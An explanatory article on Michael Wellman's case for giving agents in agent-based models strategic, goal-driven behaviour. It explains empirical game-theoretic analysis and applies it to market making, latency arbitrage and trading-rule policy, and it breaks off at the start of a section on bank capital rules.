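# Michael Wellman's case for strategic agents in agent-based models

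## Why Wellman objects to fixed behaviour rules

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many decision-makers, or agents, interact while the modeller observes the overall outcome. The agents may be households choosing where to live, traders in a market or drivers on a road network. Modellers have commonly written a simple rule in advance for how the agents behave. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who has worked on computational markets for decades, argues that for many purposes modellers should instead give the agents goals, then work out how agents with those goals would choose to act, given what the others are doing.

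Wellman made the case in Paris in May 2014 at AAMAS, an international conference on autonomous agents and multiagent systems. He had won that year's Autonomous Agents Research Award from the artificial intelligence group of the Association for Computing Machinery. IFAAMAS's *Invited Speakers* page lists his talk as "Putting the Agent in Agent-Based Modeling". The title is a dig at agent-based modeling, because researchers in artificial intelligence tend to reserve "agent" for something that pursues goals, and many of the agents in these models hardly meet that standard. An edited transcript appeared in 2016. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) condenses the argument into one paragraph of its introduction.

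Wellman objects to fixed heuristics and argues for strategic agents. A fixed heuristic is a behaviour rule that the modeller gives an agent, and it stays the same when the environment or the policy changes. A strategic agent is one whose behaviour the modeller selects because it serves that agent's goals, given what the other agents do.

### What very simple agents can show

Wellman's talk drew on two classic models that are famous for how little their agents know. The economist Thomas Schelling devised one in the 1960s, moving two kinds of coins around a chessboard to study how neighbourhoods divide by race. In *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, Axtell and Farmer describe a version on a 50-by-50 grid, with equal numbers of red and blue households. A household is content if at least three of its eight immediate neighbours share its colour. Otherwise it moves to any free square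 where it would be content.

No household in this model wants segregation, and each would happily live in a local minority, yet the households sort themselves into large blocks of red and blue. Axtell and Farmer explain that when households move without coordinating, far more of the possible arrangements look segregated than mixed. They compare the simulated grid with a map of Buffalo, New York, drawn from the 2010 census, and point to a rough similarity. The model shows that we can't infer what individuals want from the pattern they jointly produce.

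The other model concerns a continuous double auction, a market in which buy and sell orders arrive at any time and trade as soon as they match. Markets for electric power and Treasury securities use this format. If a buyer values a good at $10 and a seller can supply it for $6, a trade between them creates $4 of surplus, the total gain from trade, and the price only settles how they divide it. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced the people in a laboratory market of this kind with zero-intelligence traders, which are simulated traders that make random offers and ignore what others are doing. The only restriction was that no buyer could bid more than the good was worth to that buyer, and no seller could accept less than cost. The traders captured close to 100 percent of the available surplus.

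The restriction rules out every loss-making trade. A buyer with a high valuation also draws bids from a wider range than a buyer with a low one, so units tend to go to the buyers who value them most. Gode and Sunder concluded that the rules of the market produce much of the efficiency that economists had credited to the intelligence of traders.

Wellman does not dispute either result. *Impressions and Links from AAMAS 2014*, written each night of the conference by audience member Simon Laub, includes the remark that models sometimes need not be very complicated to provide great insights. Crude behaviour is an advantage for the questions both models answer, because if mild preferences or random bids are enough to produce the pattern, the pattern does not depend on more sophisticated behaviour.

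Fixed rules are less suitable for answering other questions about the same auction. Zero-intelligence sellers set their asking prices at random, so a buyer with time to spare would often do better to wait for a price close to cost than to keep bidding at random. Once several buyers do this and sellers respond, the prices and timing of trades will change, and perhaps the surplus too. Someone who wants to know who gains from a new trading rule therefore cannot assume that traders will pass up such profits.

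### From too many outcomes to a principle of selection

Wellman and colleagues write that agent-based modelling on its own is "in a sense too flexible", because the range of outcomes that some behaviour or other could produce is extremely open-ended. Practitioners' own descriptions of their models support this. Axtell (2000), in *Why Agents?*, treated each run as a sufficiency theorem. In Axtell and Farmer's formulation, if agents start in states S and follow behaviours B, then after N interactions they will be in new states S′. The theorem is true of the program but gives no reason to believe that anyone would adopt B.

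In *Agent-Based Modeling's Open Methodology Approach*, Davis describes how modellers use this freedom. They adjust the agents' rules, look at the large-scale pattern, and repeat until a pattern "of interest" appears. Davis admires this as an open-ended form of inquiry, but it should worry a regulator who wants a forecast, because a modeller who can keep altering the rules can reach a great many conclusions. *A bright future for financial agent-based models* (2018), though it supports the method, concedes that models with many parameters are prone to overfitting, which means matching the accidents of past data and then failing on new data.

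Seemingly technical choices can matter as much as the rules themselves. Axtell and Farmer describe a 1992 study in which Martin Nowak and Robert May placed simple agents on a grid to play a game where each player is tempted to cheat the other. Nowak and May found shifting patterns that kept cooperation fairly high. A year later, Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance showed that this result came from having all agents update at the same instant. When they relaxed that assumption, cooperation collapsed.

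Wellman argues that, of all the outcomes a simulation could produce, only those that follow from what rational agents would do deserve attention. He and his colleagues use "rational" broadly, to include approximately and boundedly rational agents, who pursue their goals with limited information or limited powers of calculation. They leave the modeller to judge which concept of rationality suits the setting, but they require a reason for giving the agents one behaviour rather than another, beyond the fact that it produces an interesting pattern.

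The narrowing step is open to question because a forecaster cares about what people will do, whether or not it is rational. Wellman's premise is therefore most persuasive for participants such as banks and trading firms, which have money at stake, chances to revise their methods and rivals who will exploit a mistake. It is less persuasive for a household that moves home once in ten years.

According to Laub's notes, Wellman presented rationality assumptions from game theory as one of six candidate principles. The others were plausible heuristics, records of how agents have behaved, records of how the whole system has behaved, evolutionary stability and the results of reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error.

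A plausible heuristic rests on the modeller's sense of what people do. Past behaviour provides evidence, but that evidence was gathered under the old conditions. A fit to the history of the whole system is weaker still, because many different sets of rules can reproduce the same history. Unlike these, game theory, evolutionary stability and reinforcement learning all tie behaviour to its payoffs, so behaviour can change when the payoffs change. They also overlap. Wellman and colleagues note that standard reinforcement learning methods are formally related to replicator dynamics, the equations evolutionary game theorists use to describe how successful strategies spread through a population.

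Laub also recorded Wellman's view that the boundary between agent-based modelling and multiagent systems research is "probably unnecessary". The fields began with different aims. Social scientists built populations of simple agents to understand a society or a market, while computer scientists built capable agents to solve problems, such as bidding well in an auction. Axtell and Farmer go further and treat the two terms as different disciplines' names for one family of techniques. Without the boundary, a modeller who needs a capable trading agent for a simulated market can use one that multiagent systems researchers have already designed.

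### When the policy changes

The difference between a fixed heuristic and a strategic agent matters most when someone uses a simulation to judge a policy. Axtell and Farmer give the example of the rule "lower prices by 5% if inventory exceeds target levels". Suppose a modeller finds that this rule fits the records of real shops, and a government then proposes a tax on unsold stock. The simulated shops will pay the tax but keep the same inventory targets and 5 percent price cuts. Real shopkeepers would probably hold less stock or cut prices sooner. The simulation would then overstate the revenue from the tax and miss much of its effect on prices.

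A little notation separates the two effects. Write F(p, b) for the outcome under policy p when agents follow behaviour b. Let b be what they do under the old policy and b′ what they would do under the new one. The true effect of the change is then

F(new, b′) − F(old, b) = [F(new, b) − F(old, b)] + [F(new, b′) − F(new, b)].

The first bracket is the direct effect of the policy if people do not react, and the second is the effect of their reaction. A model built on fixed heuristics captures only the first, but the second can be large or have the opposite sign. A policy that looks beneficial from its direct effect can therefore do harm once people adjust, and one that looks harmful can turn out to be beneficial. Wellman's group later encountered this problem in its studies of market making and banking rules.

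Economists know a close relative of this problem as the Lucas critique. In 1976 Robert Lucas criticised the statistical models that governments then used to forecast the effects of economic policy. Those forecasts relied on relationships in past data, such as the one between inflation and unemployment, continuing to hold under a new policy. Lucas objected that such relationships reflect people's decisions, which depend partly on what they expect the government to do. If a government raises inflation to lower unemployment, workers and firms will change their expectations, and the old relationship will no longer hold. The remedy was to build models that derive behaviour from things the policy does not change, such as people's preferences and the technology available to them.

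A simulation with strategic agents uses the same method, holding the agents' goals constant and letting their behaviour change. Like that method, it gives the right answer only if people's goals do stay constant and the modeller has allowed for the responses people will think of. A tax-avoidance scheme that nobody imagined when writing the program will not appear in the results, however rational the simulated taxpayers are.

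This objection applies fully to rules that cannot change, but not to every agent-based model. Axtell and Farmer allow for agents that choose among several heuristics or that learn, and an agent that learns after the tax comes in will change its prices. A narrower doubt remains about learning agents, because they may have settled on a behaviour they would abandon if they tried something else.

### The case for doing without rationality

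Agent-based modelling arose partly to escape the assumptions that Wellman wants to bring back. In 2000, Axtell listed the ease of limiting agents' rationality as one motive for the method. After the financial crisis, Jean-Claude Trichet, the president of the European Central Bank, complained that conventional models had been of little help to him. *A bright future for financial agent-based models* quotes a passage from 2010 that praises agent-based modelling because it "dispenses with the optimization assumption".

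Axtell and Farmer give several reasons for using simple behaviour rules. Standard economic models assume identical or nearly identical people who maximise a fixed measure of satisfaction and arrive at an equilibrium, a state in which nobody wants to change what they are doing. Economists adopted many of these assumptions because the mathematics is unmanageable without them. A simulation does not need them, so it can include thousands of different people who make errors, know only their neighbourhood and never reach equilibrium. Simple rules also need less computation than optimisation does, and Axtell and Farmer cite psychologists who hold that such rules can describe human decisions more accurately.

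Agent-based modelling has had real successes. Engineers used to model traffic as a fluid in a pipe, but in the 1990s researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory gave driving rules to individual vehicles and watched traffic jams form. City-scale versions with millions of vehicles followed, and Axtell and Farmer report that almost everyone now models traffic this way. Yet traffic also illustrates Wellman's point. At the same Paris conference, Laub saw MATSim, a traffic simulator that planners use to assess changes to a road network. It simulates many days to find a stable traffic pattern, and its travellers can revise their plans between days. A fixed rule works well enough for how a driver brakes, but the modellers let drivers change their route when, for example, a new bridge opens.

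Joshua Epstein, who built the early artificial society Sugarscape with Axtell, makes a more fundamental objection. In *Inverse Generative Social Science*, Epstein (2023) argues that explaining a social pattern means showing how "cognitively plausible" agents could produce it in a realistic span of time. Many game theorists instead explain a pattern by showing that it is a Nash equilibrium, a strategy profile (a list of each agent's strategy, or complete rule for acting) in which no agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Epstein replies that this leaves out how real people would reach the equilibrium.

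Wellman's favourite counter-example is an experiment at the RAND Corporation in which two accomplished researchers, Armen Alchian and John Williams, played the prisoner's dilemma 100 times. In each round a player gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Both men knew there would be exactly 100 rounds. A rational player defects in the last round because there is no later round to influence. That removes any reason to cooperate in round 99, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the only equilibrium outcome is defection throughout. Yet Alchian cooperated in 68 percent of the rounds and Williams in 78 percent. John Nash remarked that one would have thought them more rational.

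Epstein and Wellman agree more about the problem than about the solution. Epstein insists that growing a pattern in a simulation does not suffice to explain it, and that many sets of rules may generate the same pattern. This is also Wellman's complaint about flexibility. Wellman would choose among the rules by asking what serves the agents' interests, whereas Epstein would use experiments and new data on individual behaviour. Epstein's test is better for a policy already in force, because researchers can observe how people behave under it. If nobody has tried the policy, there is no such behaviour to observe yet, though laboratory experiments can supply some.

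Wellman and his colleagues argue that agent-based modellers can give up simple equations without giving up strategic choice, though their tradition has rejected both. They agree that game theorists' usual models, which must be simple enough to write down and solve, depend on simplifications whose relevance to the real case is a matter of judgement. They too want simulation, because it allows for varied agents and complicated dynamics. In their method, empirical game-theoretic analysis, they use simulation runs to estimate what different strategies earn, and look for equilibria among those strategies. An equilibrium concept can allow for mistakes. In quantal response equilibrium, for example, players make mistakes, but less often when they would lose more by them.

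This answers the charge that rational agents must be perfect calculators. It does not explain how people reach an equilibrium, and Epstein's objection still applies when the aim is to explain what ordinary people did. The equilibrium condition has a more modest use in testing a rule before it comes into force. If a trader in the simulation could earn more by dropping the behaviour the modeller assigned, a forecast that relies on that behaviour is suspect, whether or not any real trader could compute an equilibrium.

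Game theory raises a different difficulty. When the same players repeat a game, a wide range of strategies can form an equilibrium, and Axtell and Farmer recall that by the 1970s this had left theorists with little guidance about which ones to expect. Assuming rational agents may therefore narrow the open-ended set of outcomes that Wellman complained of, but not to a single outcome. The modeller must also still choose how rational the agents are. A member of the Paris audience asked where the complexity should stop if agents could run their own agent-based simulations to decide what to do. According to Laub's record, Wellman answered that "we dont restrict ahead of time what is relevant".

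## How strategic behaviour is derived from a simulation

Empirical game-theoretic analysis, or EGTA, turns simulation runs into a table of what each agent earns under different combinations of strategies. Wellman's group calls this table an empirical game and looks for Nash equilibria in it. The earliest published example Wellman and colleagues found is in William Walsh's 2001 doctoral thesis on bidding in supply chains.

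### From simulation runs to an empirical game

Wellman and colleagues illustrate the method with a small auction. Three bidders compete for three goods sold one after another. The highest bidder in each round wins the good and pays their bid. The simulator draws the bidders' valuations at random, runs the three rounds and calculates each bidder's payoff: the value of the goods won minus the price paid.

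Even here a bidder has endless possible strategies, because every bid can depend on the bidder's valuations and on earlier rounds. The analyst therefore starts with a few candidates. In this example, the bidder offers a fixed fraction (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7) of the value that the next good would add to what the bidder already holds. A bidder who offers a lower fraction makes more profit on each win but wins less often.

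The bidders are interchangeable before the simulator draws their valuations, so a strategy profile only needs to record how many of them use each strategy. With three strategies, there are only ten profiles. Luck strongly affects the payoffs in any single run, so the researchers simulated each profile 10,000 times and entered the average payoffs in the table.

When all three bidders use 0.3, each earns 51.5 on average. A bidder who switches to 0.5 while the others keep using 0.3 earns 44.2, and one who switches to 0.7 earns 28.9. Nobody gains by switching alone, so this profile is a Nash equilibrium of the empirical game, and the game has no others.

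The analyst then tests strategies that are not yet in the table. A bidder who tries 0.4 against two bidders using 0.3 earns 50.48, which is less than 51.5, so the equilibrium holds. The analyst might test 0.2 next, because 0.3 was the lowest fraction available and a lower one might earn more. Whenever a new strategy earns more, the analyst adds it to the candidates, simulates the new profiles and solves the larger game. The process ends when the analyst finds no new strategy that earns more.

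### Best responses and regret

The function uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) gives the average payoff to agent i from strategy sᵢ when the other agents use the strategies s₋ᵢ. A best response is a strategy that maximizes this payoff, given s₋ᵢ. In a Nash equilibrium, every agent plays a best response to the others. Agents may also use a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random between strategies. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed.

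Regret measures how far a profile is from equilibrium. For agent i in profile s, it is

regretᵢ(s) = max over s′ᵢ of uᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ),

and the regret of the whole profile is the largest regret of any agent. Suppose one bidder in the auction uses 0.3 and the other two use 0.7. Each of those two earns 25.6 but could earn 39.8 by switching to 0.3. The profile's regret is therefore 14.2.

### Two trading rules compared

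An invented example shows how this can change a verdict on policy. Two traders can each be patient or aggressive, and a regulator wants whichever of two trading rules gives them the larger total surplus. Simulation has produced these payoffs:

| Behaviour | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 4 each | 5 each |
| One patient, one aggressive | Patient 2, aggressive 3 | Patient 1, aggressive 6 |
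| Both aggressive | 1 each | 2 each |

If the modeller makes both traders patient, rule B produces a larger surplus than rule A, 10 rather than 8. The ranking reverses when the traders choose their own behaviour. Under rule A, a trader earns more by being patient, whether the other trader is patient (4 rather than 3) or aggressive (2 rather than 1), so both stay patient and the surplus is 8. Under rule B, a trader earns more by being aggressive in both cases (6 rather than 5, and 2 rather than 1), so both become aggressive and the surplus falls to 4.

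Testing several fixed heuristics would have missed the problem, because rule B produces more surplus than rule A whether both traders are patient, only one is (7 against 5) or neither is (4 against 2). Rule B ends up with less only because it gives traders a reason to change their behaviour.

### The cost of many agents

Real applications have far more profiles than these examples. A profile is one way to divide N interchangeable agents among S strategies, so the number of profiles is the binomial coefficient C(N + S − 1, N). For 25 agents and 10 strategies, it is C(34, 25) = 52,451,256. At one second per run, simulating each profile once would take about 20 months. *Understanding Financial Market Behavior through Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Brinkman, 2018), a thesis that Wellman supervised, studied markets with more than 10⁵⁷ profiles.

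Checking an equilibrium requires simulating far fewer profiles than filling in the whole table. To test whether 25 agents would all keep using one strategy, the analyst simulates only that profile and the nine in which a single agent switches to another strategy. Brinkman therefore first solved games with few strategies, tested each solution against the strategies left out, and added the most profitable of them when the solution failed.

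Another way to save work is to approximate the game by one with fewer players. Wiedenbeck and Wellman (2012), in *Scaling Simulation-Based Game Analysis through Deviation-Preserving Reduction*, do this while still measuring what a single agent gains by switching strategies. Suppose they reduce the 25-agent game to four players. Each player controls one agent and treats the other 24 as three blocks of eight, one for each opponent. If a player uses strategy X, two opponents use X and one uses Y, the player's payoff comes from a simulation in which 17 agents use X and eight use Y. The simulator still runs all 25 agents, but on far fewer combinations of strategies. Three blocks can divide among ten strategies in 220 ways, and the single agent can use any of the ten, which makes 10 × 220 = 2,200 profiles to simulate. At one second each, that takes 37 minutes.

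An older technique, hierarchical reduction, made all the agents in a block switch strategies together. Wiedenbeck and Wellman illustrate the problem with a network whose members pay to create links. If a whole block stops paying, the network may collapse, but if one member stops, that member may keep most of the benefits. Hierarchical reduction could therefore lead to a supposed equilibrium in which everyone pays, even though each member would gain by stopping alone.

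Under deviation-preserving reduction, a profile in which every agent uses the same single strategy is an equilibrium of the reduced game if and only if it is an equilibrium of the full game. For mixed strategies the reduction is only approximate, because it draws one strategy for each block of opponents instead of one for each opponent. If each opponent is aggressive with probability one half, all 24 will be aggressive in about one draw in 17 million, but all three blocks will be aggressive in one draw in eight. A four-player game also can't contain more than four strategies at once, so it can misrepresent equilibria that mix more than four.

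Wiedenbeck and Wellman tested the method on games small enough to analyse in full and found that it approximated the true equilibria better than earlier reductions did. The error can be arbitrarily large, but Brinkman reports that the approximation typically works well when no single agent has much effect on the others' payoffs. That condition fits a market of many small traders better than one with a dominant dealer. Sokota, Ho and Wiedenbeck (2019), in *Learning Deviation Payoffs in Simulation-Based Games*, instead trained neural networks on a tiny fraction of a game's outcomes to predict the payoffs from switching strategies.

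### Generating strategies by reinforcement learning

Hand-written candidate strategies cover only what the analyst has thought of. In 2009, Julian Schvartzman and Wellman began using reinforcement learning to find new trading strategies, which outperformed earlier hand-coded ones in continuous double auctions. In 2017, Marc Lanctot and colleagues at DeepMind published a general version of this approach, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which uses neural networks to learn the strategies.

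Each round of PSRO begins with an empirical game built from the strategies found so far. The program picks a mixture of those strategies for the opponents to play. For each player in turn, it then trains a new strategy to earn as much as possible against opponents who keep to that mixture. It adds the new strategies to the empirical game and starts the next round. If the opponents were playing the current equilibrium and training always found a best response, a round with no improvement would prove that no player could gain by switching to any other strategy. Reinforcement learning may miss a better strategy, so a round with no improvement doesn't prove this in practice.

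The choice of opponents also matters, because a strategy trained only against the current equilibrium may do badly against other opponents. Some versions of PSRO therefore make opponents use every earlier strategy at least occasionally. Wellman and colleagues say that nobody yet knows which choice is best for a given game. They also show that adding a strategy doesn't always bring the analysis closer to the answer. In their example with four strategies, adding them in numerical order produces equilibria whose regret in the full game is 3, 4, 5 and then 0. Adding a best response at the first step would have selected the fourth strategy and finished the search immediately.

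Most EGTA studies also discard the order of events, because their tables record only what each complete strategy earns. An equilibrium in such a table can depend on an empty threat. Suppose an established firm plans a price war if a rival enters its market, so the rival stays out. Neither firm would gain by changing its strategy alone, since the rival would face a price war if it entered, and the established firm never has to fight one while the rival stays out. But if the rival did enter, the established firm would do better by sharing the market than by fighting.

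Perfect Bayesian equilibrium excludes plans like this. Each agent's plan must be the best available at every point where the agent might have to act, given its beliefs about what it cannot observe, and those beliefs must be consistent with the strategies being played. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, developed a practical algorithm for finding such equilibria in two-player games. They proved it correct for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and it performed well in experiments on other two-player games. They then used these equilibria to choose the opponents in a version of PSRO that keeps the order of moves. In games with complicated hidden information, this produced better empirical games than using ordinary Nash equilibria did. The algorithm cannot yet handle a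 market with dozens of traders.

### Training all the agents together

Some researchers skip the table of payoffs and let every agent learn at once inside the model. *ADAGE* (Evans, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) includes the policy-maker among the learners. In one of its simulations, a government sets taxes on income and assets to raise the total welfare of households, while each household decides how much to work and save. The households' learned rules take the tax rates as an input, so their behaviour can change with the rates without retraining. An EGTA study would normally need a new empirical game for each set of rates. Welfare was higher under the learned taxes than under no taxes, and households worked less, consumed more and saved a smaller share of their income.

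This approach has the same aim as Wellman's, since the agents respond to the policy, but it is difficult to know when they have finished responding. Evans and colleagues approximate an equilibrium and leave guarantees of reaching one to other work. In *ABIDES-MARL*, Cheridito, Dupret and Wu (2025) look more closely at the gap between such an approximation and an equilibrium, using a simulated financial market. The agents, which all learn together, are a trader who must buy 1,000 units over 20 periods, another who knows the asset's true value, and several market makers who quote prices.

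Cheridito and colleagues call the result "equilibrium-like" if repeated training runs lead to similar markets and earnings, and they explain why this falls short of a Nash equilibrium. Their algorithm improves each strategy in small steps, so it can settle on one even when a very different strategy would earn more. It also learns little about market conditions that rarely arise during training.

They then froze the other agents and retrained the buyer alone, which is in effect a test for regret. They did this in 12 settings where the other learning agents followed simple linear rules. In two of them, the jointly trained buyer had bought nothing. In nine of the remaining ten, retraining lowered the average price the buyer paid. Buying the same amount in every period beat the jointly trained strategy in all ten. Eight of those ten settings also penalised the buyer for delay, so price was not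 all that mattered, but the two without a penalty gave the same result. A market can therefore look settled even though one of its traders could easily do better. Joint training is still a useful source of strategies, which an analyst can then test as EGTA requires.

### How far to trust the equilibrium

An equilibrium in EGTA holds only among the strategies that people or programs have tried. Sampling error aside, the regret an analyst calculates is a lower bound, because an untried strategy might gain more. Brinkman therefore tested each equilibrium against a wider set of strategies and added any that gained. PSRO searches more widely still. Wellman and colleagues concede that little theory connects equilibria among a limited set of strategies with equilibria of the full game, so confidence has to come mainly from experiments. Even so, a modeller who relies on a fixed heuristic has tested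 it against no alternatives.

Noise in the payoffs can also create false equilibria. Wellman and colleagues generated 100 random auction games and found many false equilibria when they ran each profile 100 times. The number fell steadily as they increased the runs to 1,000. Analysts can estimate the remaining uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means resampling the recorded payoffs to build alternative versions of the table and recalculating the regret in each. In a small auction with only 20 runs per profile, this gave an average regret of 0.24 and a 95 percent upper limit of 0.72, compared with a true regret of 0.01. More runs reduce the noise but can require a lot of computing time. One supply-chain simulation took seven hours of processor time per run. Correcting for chance variation in consumer demand cut the number of runs needed by up to half.

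When a game has several equilibria, the analyst may get more than one forecast. If two aggressive traders in the invented example instead earned 3 each under rule A, both-aggressive would also be an equilibrium, because a trader who turned patient would fall from 3 to 2. Rule A would then yield a surplus of 8 or 6, both above rule B's 4. If the ranges for the two rules overlapped, the equilibria alone would not show which rule was better. Analysts usually search from many starting points to find as many equilibria as they can, though they may still miss some. They can also model how a population of agents learns and see which profiles it settles on, but the answer then depends on the learning process they assume.

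Finally, real agents may not reach any equilibrium. Finding one can be very hard even for a computer, and simulated populations that copy successful strategies sometimes cycle between them without settling. Brinkman treats low regret as a sign of plausibility, because agents are less likely to notice a small gain from switching. This makes approximate equilibria more plausible, but it can do the same for other profiles. Suppose that under the original rule B an aggressive trader facing a patient one earned 5.01 instead of 6. Aggression would still be the only equilibrium, with a surplus of 4. But two patient traders would each be giving up only 0.01, so they might well stay patient and keep their surplus of 10. An analyst who reported only the equilibrium would reject rule B because of a gain that traders might never notice, so the surplus at other low-regret profiles is worth reporting too.

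## What changed when traders, banks and firms could adapt

Wellman's group has used EGTA to study trading rules, bank regulation and emissions permits. The traders in its market studies are more capable versions of Gode and Sunder's zero-intelligence traders. They still make random offers, but each trader chooses the range of profit to demand. A buyer who values a security at 100,000 and demands a profit of 250 to 500 will bid between 99,500 and 99,750. A trader can also accept the best available price if it gives a large enough share of the profit demanded. The researchers use EGTA to find which of these settings form an equilibrium in a given market.

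### Whether narrow spreads mean a better market

The bid-ask spread is the gap between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell. Someone who wants to trade at once has to accept the worse price, so a wide spread looks like a high cost of trading. Researchers often use spreads to judge how well a market serves its traders, because real trading records don't show what each trader thought the security was worth. A simulation contains those valuations, so Wellman and Wah (2017), in *Strategic Agent-Based Modeling of Financial Markets*, could compare spreads with surplus directly.

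Wellman and Wah simulated trading in one security in a continuous double auction with 25 or 66 traders, who returned at random times to place an order for a single unit. Each trader's valuation depended on a common value, which fluctuated over time, and on private reasons for trading, such as offsetting another risk. They analysed 21 versions of this market, varying the number of traders, the length of trading, how often traders returned and how sharply the common value moved. Surplus generally rose with the length of trading, because traders who came back could make trades they had missed or reverse bad ones.

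Six versions of the market had more than one equilibrium, so Wellman and Wah could compare spreads with surplus across equilibria of the same market. Spreads ranked the equilibria in the same order as surplus in only two of the six. Measuring the spread only when trades took place also gave two out of six. Six cases are few, but a second test also suggested that spreads are a poor guide to surplus. In one version of the market, the researchers gave every trader the same setting. When they raised the most that traders would demand from 125 to 1,000, the quoted spread widened but total surplus hardly changed.

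One reason is that the price of a trade only divides the surplus, so when a buyer pays more, the seller gains what the buyer loses. Wellman and Wah point out that economists developed the spread at the time of trade for markets in which a dealer sets the prices. This measure emphasises the gain of the trader who accepts a waiting offer and leaves out the gain of the trader who made it. The criticism depends more on observing surplus than on letting traders adapt, since traders' behaviour was fixed in the second test.

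### When a market maker helps investors

A market maker offers to buy and to sell at the same time and earns the spread between the two prices. Investors can then trade without waiting for each other, but the market maker's profit may come at their expense. In *Welfare Effects of Market Making in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wah, Wright and Wellman (2017) asked when investors are better off with a market maker.

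Their argument starts from a market with two buyers and two sellers. Suppose, for example, that the buyers value a unit at $10 and $6, the sellers value theirs at $8 and $4, and all four make offers equal to their valuations. The best outcome is for the $10 buyer to trade with the $4 seller, for a surplus of $6. But if the $10 buyer and the $8 seller arrive first, they will trade with each other, and the other two will then trade as well. Each trade creates a surplus of $2, so the total is only $4.

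A market maker who buys at $6.50 and sells at $7.50 prevents this. The $10 buyer and the $4 seller each trade with the market maker and gain $2.50, the market maker earns $1, and the other two stay out. Investors now gain $5 in total instead of $4. However, a third of the possible orders of arrival produce the best outcome without a market maker, so investors would gain about $4.67 on average without one. If the market maker charged a spread of $1.50, investors would gain only $4.50, leaving them worse off on average even though total surplus would be higher.

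Investors who can return to the market also need a market maker less, because they can correct early mistakes by trading again. Wah and colleagues therefore varied how long trading lasted and how often investors came back. They studied 30 environments with 25 or 66 investors, who chose among 13 bidding settings. The market maker chose among seven strategies, each placing 100 buy orders and 100 sell orders around an estimate of the security's final value, with a fixed gap between the buy and sell orders. The researchers found equilibria with and without the market maker, then compared the surplus.

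The table shows investors' total surplus, excluding market makers' profits, in four environments where each investor returned about once every 2,000 time steps. A range means the researchers found several equilibria.

| Investors and length of trading | No market maker | One market maker | Two market makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 investors, 1,000 steps | 1,041–1,351 | 1,593–1,596 | 1,835–2,062 |
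| 25 investors, 4,000 steps | 5,616 | 5,701–5,797 | 6,549–6,946 |
| 25 investors, 12,000 steps | 11,669 | 11,879–12,014 | 12,480–13,292 |
| 66 investors, 24,000 steps | 41,563–42,413 | 38,817–39,367 | Not tested |

In the last row, a single market maker raised total surplus by between 622 and 1,529 but earned at least 3,668, leaving investors 5 to 8 percent worse off. There were so many investors, with so much time to trade with each other, that they could capture most of the available surplus without it. The market maker also returned to the market about ten times as often as they did, so it had fresher information.

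Adding one market maker raised total surplus in all 18 environments with 25 investors. Investors clearly gained in nine, clearly lost in two, and gained or lost in the other seven depending on which equilibria Wah and colleagues compared. In all seven environments where they tested two market makers, investors did better than with one or none, because competition between the market makers narrowed spreads.

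Investors demanded less profit when a market maker was present. In the shortest market with 25 investors, the average profit they demanded fell from about 370 or 750, depending on the equilibrium, to between 115 and 164. Without a market maker, an investor had to bid cautiously in case someone with newer information accepted the offer. Investors following a fixed heuristic would have kept bidding cautiously after the reason for caution had weakened. Wah and colleagues measured the full effect of introducing a market maker by comparing equilibria with and without one, but they did not report how much of it came from this change in bidding.

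The study also strengthens the case against relying on spreads, because a market maker narrowed the typical spread in almost every environment, including some where investors lost money.

The market maker's effect on investors depended on which strategies the investors could choose. In an earlier version with the same title, Wah and Wellman (2015) found that investors with plenty of time to trade were often worse off with a market maker. The 2017 study gave investors more strategies, including some that kept demanding a sizeable profit however long trading lasted, and the effect on patient investors became less clear. It also slightly changed how investors arrived, so the new strategies may not explain the whole difference.

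### Choosing a market that slows everyone down

Traders can also profit from speed. Suppose someone is selling a share for $10.00 on one exchange while someone on another offers to buy it for $10.02. A trader who sees both prices first can buy at $10.00 and sell at $10.02 before anyone else reacts. This is called latency arbitrage, and firms have spent billions of dollars on faster connections to gain advantages of a thousandth or even a millionth of a second. Wellman and Wah report that in their 2013 simulation of two linked markets, latency arbitrage reduced total surplus even without counting the cost of competing for speed.

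One proposal was to replace continuous trading with frequent call markets. A call market collects orders for a short time, perhaps a second, then matches them all at a single price. Arriving a millisecond earlier brings almost no advantage, because all the orders are matched together. But if continuous markets stay open, the call market works only if traders choose it.

In *Strategic Market Choice*, Wah, Hurd and Wellman (2015) simulated 21 fast traders and 21 slow ones, each choosing a market and one of six bidding settings for it. Fast traders returned about once every 250 time steps and slow traders about once every 500. The call market matched orders every 100 steps. They also placed some traders permanently in each market, because otherwise no trader would have a reason to be the first to move to an empty one.

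In a continuous market, a slow trader's order can go out of date when the security's value changes, and a fast trader can then profit from it. Slow traders therefore tended to move to the call market when fast traders weren't there, but the fast traders followed them. The researchers found no equilibrium in which the two groups stayed apart. A modeller who assumed that fast traders would stay in the continuous market would have wrongly predicted that slow traders could keep avoiding them by moving to the call market.

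Slow traders still generally did better when everyone used the call market. In one environment they earned 6,353 when everyone used it and 5,887 when everyone used the continuous market. Fast traders lost more than slow traders gained, earning 14,697 instead of 15,355, so total surplus was about 1 percent lower. In another environment slow traders earned 18 to 24 percent more in the call market, and total surplus was also higher. When prices tended to return quickly to their usual level, out-of-date orders were less risky and the choice of market mattered much less.

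Three of the four environments also had an equilibrium with everyone in the continuous market. A new call market could therefore fail even if slow traders would prefer it once others had joined. In the fourth environment, which had the most permanent traders, traders chose only the call market in equilibrium.

The model simplifies the race for speed considerably. Its fast traders just visit twice as often as slow ones, and nobody can change markets once trading begins. The approximation also caused errors. When Wah, Hurd and Wellman rechecked the equilibria, some estimated losses from switching markets were negative, meaning a trader would have gained by leaving a supposed equilibrium.

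### Bank rules and networks of credit

The Basel rules are international standards that require banks to hold enough capital to absorb losses. Under the second version, Basel II, a bank must hold capital worth 8 percent of its assets after adjusting for their risk. Some critics argue that such rules can make a crisis worse.

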